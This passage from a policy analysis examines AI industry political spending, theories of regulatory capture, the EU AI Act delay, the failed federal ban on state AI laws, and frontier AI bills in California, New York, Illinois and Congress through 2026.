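Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the Bores race, but that politicians did not seem to fear it afterwards. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but Leading the Future's behaviour supports him. It barely celebrated its victory, and a person who knew its strategy said it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way. OpenAI had begun to distance itself from the group, even though the company's president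 was a leading donor. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Carson said in July that members of Congress were introducing more AI bills, which suggests the threat had not silenced them.

The threat of industry spending may still lead ambitious state politicians to avoid the subject of AI safety, because Bores lost and Public First could not spend $12 million to protect every legislator who sponsored a safety bill. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and it can use the unspent money as a warning. It told reporters that 2028 "will show who actually cares" and that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort".

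The AI industry's donors could afford far more. The whole $79 million is less than 0.02% of the roughly $500 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together expected to invest in 2026. But the industry lacks a reliable way to turn money into votes on an issue where most voters disagree with it. Advertisements about other subjects might avoid that problem, but opponents have learned to tell voters who paid for them.

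Leading the Future's opponents now hope to use deterrence too. Carson said after the election that "we showed our might", and Guardrails Alliance wants "to make AI money politically toxic". The Democratic wave may have caused most of their victories, just as a Republican year probably caused Fairshake's victory over Brown. Politicians may still hesitate to accept help from Leading the Future in 2028, because they remember the nickname and the defeat better than the national swing.

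Donors can also use money to win goodwill without attacking anyone. AI company executives and other donors linked to the industry gave $108,887 to the campaign of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and $104,300 to that of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. Both men were certain to keep their seats, so their donors were probably hoping that whoever controlled the next House would listen to them. A win rate doesn't measure whether that will happen.

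## Have AI companies captured the people who regulate them?

An industry that loses an election or a vote can still shape policy when officials write the detailed rules and decide how strictly to enforce them. AI companies have plenty of influence at that stage, because they employ most of the lobbyists who work on AI and know far more about their models than any official does. But nobody has shown that they have captured a regulator in the strict sense. In the United States, capture would be hard to show because Congress has not created an agency to regulate frontier labs.

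### Regulation as something to buy

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that companies often want to be regulated. In his view, regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He described an exchange in which an industry offers a party votes, campaign money and other help, and the party uses the state's power to coerce people on the industry's behalf.

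Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer rules that keep out new competitors to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. Another was the federal airline board, which had let in no new major airlines since 1938. Rules can also hold back a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

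Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea.

### Five firms against 250 million people

To explain why voters would put up with this, Stigler borrowed an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Olson had argued that a small group of producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers.

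Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost five firms $1 billion each and save 250 million people $40 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the firms would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $100 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points. One firm could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to gain, because cutting the chance of a $1 billion loss by 50 percentage points is worth $500 million to it.

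Supporters of the rule could perhaps run an equally effective campaign for the same price. But someone who gave $20 to it would raise the rule's chance of passing by only one in ten million. Since the rule would save her $40, her expected gain is less than a thousandth of a cent. She will also save the $40 if the rule passes without her help, so she has little reason to contribute. Most people in her position won't find out that the rule exists.

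The example leaves out nonprofits, unions and ambitious politicians, who often protect the public by organising voters who would never organise themselves. It also leaves out the many people who campaign out of anger or principle. Some of AI's costs fall heavily on small groups, such as illustrators who lose their livelihoods, and these groups have as much reason to fight as the firms do. The example also assumes that all five firms want the same thing, but the frontier labs no longer do.

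### Winning officials over without paying them

Later writers described how an industry can win officials over without offering them anything. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner wrote about information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. James Kwak, another legal scholar, described cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook and sincerely believe they are serving the public. Both could easily happen with AI. Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, as von Knebel points out in a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Officials who can't hire an expert may have to ask the company they oversee for advice.

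Capture can also weaken regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets officials to soften rules or stop enforcing them. In the book's conclusion, they say they think industries now probably try this far more often than they try to expand regulation. If so, the main danger with AI is that companies will get weak rules or none, and Stigler's theory is a poor guide to that danger.

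### What would prove capture

Stigler thought that economists should infer a law's purpose from its effects. By this reasoning, a rule that made the railroads richer was intended to do so. This makes capture much too easy to find, because almost every rule leaves somebody better off. Even an admirer of Stigler's article wrote in ProMarket that he "overclaims".

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They want anyone who alleges it to show three things:

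1. A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suspicious circumstances are not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. Olney thought the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected. They think the airline board in Stigler's article comes closest to meeting their standard, but that even there, proof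 that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In the simplest version of their model, a rule has benefits B and costs K, and capture destroys value C. They call capture weak if B − K − C is above zero, which means the rule is still worth having, and strong if it is below zero, which means the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the rule.

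In the example with five firms, B is $10 billion and K is $5 billion. If lobbyists weaken the rule so that the public loses $3 billion of the benefit, the rule still has a net benefit of $2 billion, and repealing it would be a mistake. Capture would have to destroy more than $5 billion of the benefit to make the rule worse than no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

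### What policy experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies were influencing American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

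The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, describing it as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews. Companies told officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, for instance, or published voluntary safety policies that could become the template for a law. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and the control of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, which they knew more about than anyone else in the room.

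The number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Some came straight from government. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

Yet most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried about what might come next, mainly weak rules or none. Only four of them called donations an important channel of influence, but they answered before the AI super PACs existed, so their answers are now partly out of date. People from the companies might also have described the same meetings as ordinary consultation.

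A job move is weak evidence that a company changed anyone's mind. OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, in 2026, but he had already made a proposal favourable to labs while working at think tanks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that labs could volunteer for oversight by private bodies and in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Companies can support people who already agree with them, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said they do with academics. This can still affect policy, because officials who want such a job later can see which opinions would help them get one.

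Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The count is good evidence of how hard companies push, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because arguing against regulation is not capture until policy shifts, and a company can break copyright law without influencing any regulator.

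### Who supplies the evidence

Federal agencies in the United States generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies, then removed mass mailings and anything under two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used language models to help identify and classify the sources in each comment, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for the length of their comments.

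Businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made 55% of all self-citations, only 10 were businesses.

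The study makes it unlikely that companies win by overwhelming officials with citations. It does not rule out an advantage in information, because a lab that keeps its test results secret will also cite very little. Several of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried about such withholding. Firms may also leave the detailed argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of the comments changed a rule, but they cite earlier research finding that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules.

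Tran and colleagues discarded more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals. Their example of a mass mailing is a pair of nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner, complaining that OpenAI and Google wanted special exceptions in copyright law. They excluded such letters partly because earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. People with a serious grievance had overcome Olson's problem and organised, but they chose a form of protest that officials can easily ignore.

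### The European code and the delay

The European Union is a better place to look for capture, because it has an AI law and officials who enforce it. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and separate duties for companies that sell or use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, lending and medical devices.

Companies lobbied hard while legislators were writing the Act. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that senior members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, held 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who had been critical of the technology industry. He co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. The Act still passed in 2024 with duties on general-purpose models, though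 with lighter ones for many open-source models.

A voluntary code of practice spells out how developers can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, but model developers also had their own workshops, which campaigners called privileged access. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The final code of July 2025 has a shorter compulsory list, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

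The code is a doubtful case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. If the public interest includes protection from unfair treatment by AI, dropping discrimination from the list moved the code away from that interest and made the companies' work easier. But the drafters included AI safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who had their own reasons to focus on catastrophes. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the final version still contained commitments some companies didn't want to make.

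The later delay looks more suspicious. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Birhane and colleagues note that by October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was explicitly advocating deregulation. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

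The Act's own aims, which include protecting people's health, safety and rights, are a reasonable definition of the public interest. By that definition, the delay seems to be a shift towards industry, since job applicants have to wait longer for protection against faulty screening software. The Commission defended the delay by saying that the technical standards on how companies should comply were late. Without those standards, the Act's duties might have cost a lot and protected hardly anyone. Whether the delay harmed the public therefore depends on how well the rules would have worked before the standards were ready.

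The companies' public letter shows that they sought a delay, but it is much harder to show that they caused it. Some governments also wanted one, as did Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had impressed the Commission. The Trump administration was then pressing Europe to relax its technology rules. The Commission might well have postponed the duties even if no company had written to it.

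The case for capture would be much stronger if companies had helped delay the standards. In early 2024, an anonymous interviewee suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write them. This is only a suspicion, but those bodies' minutes and drafts could confirm or refute it.

Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected bodies approve it, as they did here. The delay is therefore a plausible but unproven case of capture. It would be weak, corrosive capture at most, because most of the Act survived. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the frontier labs probably gained less than the companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

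### Are safety rules a trap for rivals?

David Sacks accused the labs of wanting regulation for their own benefit, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. Regulation can help large companies by burdening smaller competitors more. If a safety law required $20 million a year of testing and paperwork, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

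This can happen even when a rule does good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can, and the bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Sincere campaigners can help companies that have selfish motives. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. Both groups supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. R Street argues that AI safety campaigners similarly persuade legislators that a danger is real, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules to suit their clients. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) likewise expects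 laws written for a particular technology to entrench established companies, and would rather have AI governed by general laws on fraud, contracts and injury.

The best evidence for the accusation is that Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing is a very direct way to control who enters a market. Ball identifies two subtler dangers. A threshold that covers only the leading models today will cover smaller companies' models in a few years, as the technology gets cheaper. And companies that let anyone download their models often can't monitor how people use them, so a law that required monitoring could shut them out without mentioning them.

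But Altman did not stick to his proposal. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI's president then became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. If OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out its rivals, it pursued that aim very inconsistently.

Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 did not share Sacks's worry either. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought the theory "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A newcomer who can afford such a run can also afford to comply with regulation. Politics also does not always favour the biggest firms. In Stigler's own figures on the oil import limits, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while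 the largest got only 3.8%.

Some of Anthropic's proposals would also be a strange way to shut out rivals. Dario Amodei wants a compulsory wait before a lab uses a new model to build the next one, which would burden the leading labs most because they have the most capable models. He also asks to stay liable in court after obeying the law, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to do. He may still be acting out of self-interest, since Anthropic might expect a stricter law otherwise. But the proposals suggest that legislators should judge each rule by whom it burdens, rather than reject it because a leading lab likes it.

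### How officials can recover their independence

Governments have undone capture before. Congress began stripping the airline board of its powers in 1978 and later abolished it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling. Legislators, not the industry, had caused some of that agency's problems by giving it potentially incompatible aims, according to research that Moss and Carpenter describe. Congress could repeat the mistake with AI by asking one agency both to promote the industry and to restrain it.

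Less drastic remedies can also work. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of mine safety in which enforcement responded to changes in political leadership and public attention as well as to the industry's influence. They also recommend independent experts, officials whose job is to argue against the agency's prevailing view, and programmes that give consumers a voice. They would extend White House review of new rules to cases in which an agency fails to act, which matters for AI because companies often gain most from inaction.

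Wei and colleagues put more emphasis on money and staff. They want the government to fund its own technical experts, so that officials can check what companies tell them, and to enforce stricter limits on the jobs officials take after leaving government. Most of their interviewees doubted that making companies disclose their lobbying would be enough.

The outside evaluators whom the labs have promised to let in could give officials an independent source of information. But evaluators who work inside a lab every day are unusually exposed to cultural capture. If the lab can choose them, pay them or decline to renew their access, they also have a financial reason to be lenient. A government could reduce both risks by paying the evaluators from a levy on all the labs, moving them between companies every year or two, and having them report to a public agency.

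A halt would require less oversight than conditions on development would. Officials would still have to decide which models it covered and check that nobody was training one in secret, but they would not have to judge every new model's test results. Conditions are much easier to pass, but they give companies a new chance to influence the regulator each time they release a model.

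## What laws have passed against the industry's wishes?

No state has passed a frontier AI law that all the leading labs opposed, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. California, New York and Illinois now put legal duties on the frontier labs, but none of the three laws gives officials the power to block a model. AI companies' allies in Washington tried and failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to block state AI laws.

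### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill contained a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. Supporters put the clause in a budget bill to avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate.

Senate rules restrict provisions in a budget bill that are not mainly about money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, therefore made the ban on state AI laws a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of some extra broadband money would have to pause their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. By the end, states that refused would lose only their share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal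 (2025) reported.

Some technology leaders had welcomed the ban, but the labs were already divided. Sam Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, while Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban.

More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter against the ban, and 40 state attorneys general called it "irresponsible" in another letter, StateScoop reported. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected. So did a group of parents whose children had died after online harms. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

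Cruz tried to save the ban by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The deal would shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Cruz said that Trump called the deal "a terrific agreement". Blackburn backed out within a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

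### Who the 99 were

All 47 senators in the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to strike the ban. The exception was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed Trump's wider bill.

The count greatly overstates how many senators disliked the ban. Only four Republicans, Blackburn among them, had vocally opposed it from the start, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Those four and the 47 Democrats made 51, the smallest possible majority. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, the vote could have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Jim Steyer, who runs a children's advocacy group and opposed the ban, also thought that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.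 Once Blackburn had abandoned the deal, the other Republicans had little reason to go on record for an unpopular clause that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to strike it.

The vote still defeated a measure that the president, a powerful committee chairman and part of the industry wanted. But the winning coalition cared mostly about states' rights, children and musicians, and few of the governors asked to slow the training of frontier models. The vote is therefore good evidence that Congress won't leave AI without any rules, but it does little to show that Congress would restrain development.

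The bias towards the status quo also helped the winners, who only had to keep a power that the states already had.

### Preemption since then

The White House next tried to put the ban into the annual defence bill, and failed again. It then ordered the Justice Department to take action against states with their own AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, recounts this in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She opposes the policy and is sponsoring a rival bill, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

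Trump's December 2025 order could not cancel any state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to win in court. That is harder when Congress has passed no AI statute for a state law to conflict with. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move on preemption since December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) states its position. The order can still discourage legislators in states that don't want to pay for a long court case.

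In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the preemption clause made it "net-negative as written". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

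Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced the part on frontier models as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, this version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state laws but also give the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

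By December, the three leading federal bills on frontier AI set federal rules but left stronger state laws in place. Eighteen months earlier, the politicians writing AI bills had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without offering any federal rules in return. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Preemption could come back as part of a bargain. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy and commerce committee, promised after the 2025 vote to keep working for it, but from January 2027 preemption can't pass without Democratic votes. Some Democrats might agree to it in exchange for a strong enough federal law, as Trahan was ready to do in June.

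### California's two bills

Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred companies from releasing or using an AI model if, despite safeguards, it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that few if any models had reached. Before training one, a company would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the company would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place.

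OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, mainly over the threat of liability, which they said would drive developers away and discourage companies from letting anyone download their models. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other critics argued that the bill's fixed threshold could catch routine work and miss smaller but dangerous models as training methods improved (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

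Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but thought the bill regulated models based on their size and ignored how people used them. Some of that criticism was fair, but most of the companies are based in California, and theories of the structural power of business would also predict a veto.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and let employees warn the authorities without punishment. It has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but several technology trade groups still opposed it. The New Republic describes the signing as the end of a years-long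 lobbying battle.

SB 53 can't halt development, and it probably hasn't slowed it much. Trahan points out that the law has been in force since January and that California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies, and she argues from this that sensible rules don't make the country lose its lead. Her example does show that light rules do little harm to competitiveness, but we can't infer from a law that hardly delays anyone how a stricter one would affect competition with China.

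AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency laws are the right place to start because the technology changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. The laws' effect depends on how officials apply them, which Ziosi (2026) examines for California in *Trust but Verify*. Trahan writes that California will soon begin certifying independent evaluators to work with the labs.

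### What New York cut and Illinois kept

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like the bill Newsom had vetoed, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The amended law is still stricter than California's in one way, because developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

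New York also dropped an audit requirement during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A news report by Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says instead that New York requires a single audit. The first account is more likely to be right, because *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), says that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit.

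Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the largest AI developers must pay an independent auditor to check every year that they are complying. NetChoice, TechNet and other trade groups objected that such audits had no agreed standards yet and nobody was certified to do them. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

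Illinois's SB 315 is the closest example of a frontier AI law passed over organised industry opposition, but the industry was divided, as OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. They had a practical reason to do so. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, and OpenAI told the Illinois senate that three matching laws could help to create a "de facto national direction of travel". The Illinois law also stops the state's towns and counties from writing their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The labs thus got some of the uniformity they had wanted from federal preemption, though they also had to accept an auditor.

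The auditor checks only whether a company keeps its own promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said a company could do everything in its framework and still end up with "a risky thing to have out in the world". Some frameworks are also too vague to audit. NYU Stern quotes one lab's promise that it "may also solicit external expert input", which doesn't require the lab to do anything.

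The fines are small too. A $3 million penalty would be 0.6% of revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.015% for one that takes in $20 billion. A large lab might worry more about bad publicity from a failed audit, because the law requires it to publish the report, with redactions.

| State bill | Clause that could stop a model | Outside audit | Deadline for incident reports |
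|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Ban on releasing or using a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yearly | 72 hours |
| SB 53, California (2025) | None | None | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, as amended) | None | None | 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | None | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours |

Legislators in California and New York passed a clause that could stop a model, and in each state the governor removed it. The legislators, who are closer to the public, chose a stricter rule than the governors, who have to answer for the whole state economy. Because each bill needed the governor's signature, companies had to persuade only one person in each state.

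### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Eleven cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the lab heads called for a slowdown, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Another bipartisan bill, from Ted Lieu of California, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

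The main proposals in December go further. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and what happens before anyone has found a danger.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would put independent evaluators inside the largest labs and make companies report near misses as well as accidents. If a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to argue case by case about what counts as failure.

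Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, based on tests by independent organisations. The burden of proof would move to the company, as with a new medicine. This would delay some releases, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from using a model in private to build a better one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, covers that gap. Government evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by acting in ways nobody intended. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into training, such as compute. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had addressed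 the pace of development so directly. Officials could in principle set the permitted growth at zero, which would halt progress rather than slow it, though companies would surely argue in court that Congress had not intended this.

The bill's weakness is that most of its powers would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the delayed powers would start around the end of 2028, weeks before Trump leaves office.

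Only the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, would impose a halt from the first day.

| Bill | Strongest restraint | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Pausing a model whose developer has not dealt with a catastrophic risk | Conditions |
| MONITOR | No release without government approval | Conditions strict enough to delay releases |
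| SAFE AI | Legal limits on the growth of capabilities | Slowdown |
| Sanders and Casar | No advanced AI until rules exist, and no superintelligence | Halt |

### The votes each bill would need

All of these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will be more receptive because Democrats won both chambers in November.

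Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and gained more than 40 in 2026, so they have roughly 255 or more. In the Senate they need at least 51 seats for control, because the Republican vice president breaks ties. These minimums set an upper limit on how many Republicans a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted:

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed, at most |
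|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 |

Each Senate seat that Democrats hold above 51 reduces by one the number of Republican senators needed to end debate and the number needed to override a veto. But an override always takes seven more Republicans than ending debate does, and those who vote for it would have to defy a president of their own party. Congress has overridden only about 7% of ordinary vetoes in American history.

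FRONTIER looks the most likely to win the votes of nine Republican senators. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking. SAFE has one Republican supporter and MONITOR has none. The assumption that every Democrat would vote yes is also weakest for the Sanders bill, since many have backed lighter rules and some represent districts that depend on the technology industry.

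Trump might sign a law that set conditions. His administration has already temporarily kept two of Anthropic's models off the market, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise its current approach. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But Trump has refused a slowdown outright, so SAFE's limits on growth and the Sanders bill would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

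Supporters of slowing AI could attach a clause to a bill that Trump needs, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Republicans were defending military pay and weapons programmes in that vote, and a clause that slowed AI would make the bill harder to pass. But a modest clause could still get through, because few members want to vote against a defence bill.

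In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The vote arithmetic supports this forecast. Conditions on AI development are achievable before 2029, but a compulsory slowdown or halt would require either Trump to change his mind or about a third of Senate Republicans to vote against him.

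### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general can act without these votes. Voters in 43 states elect them, and they can sue under consumer protection laws that are much older than AI. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

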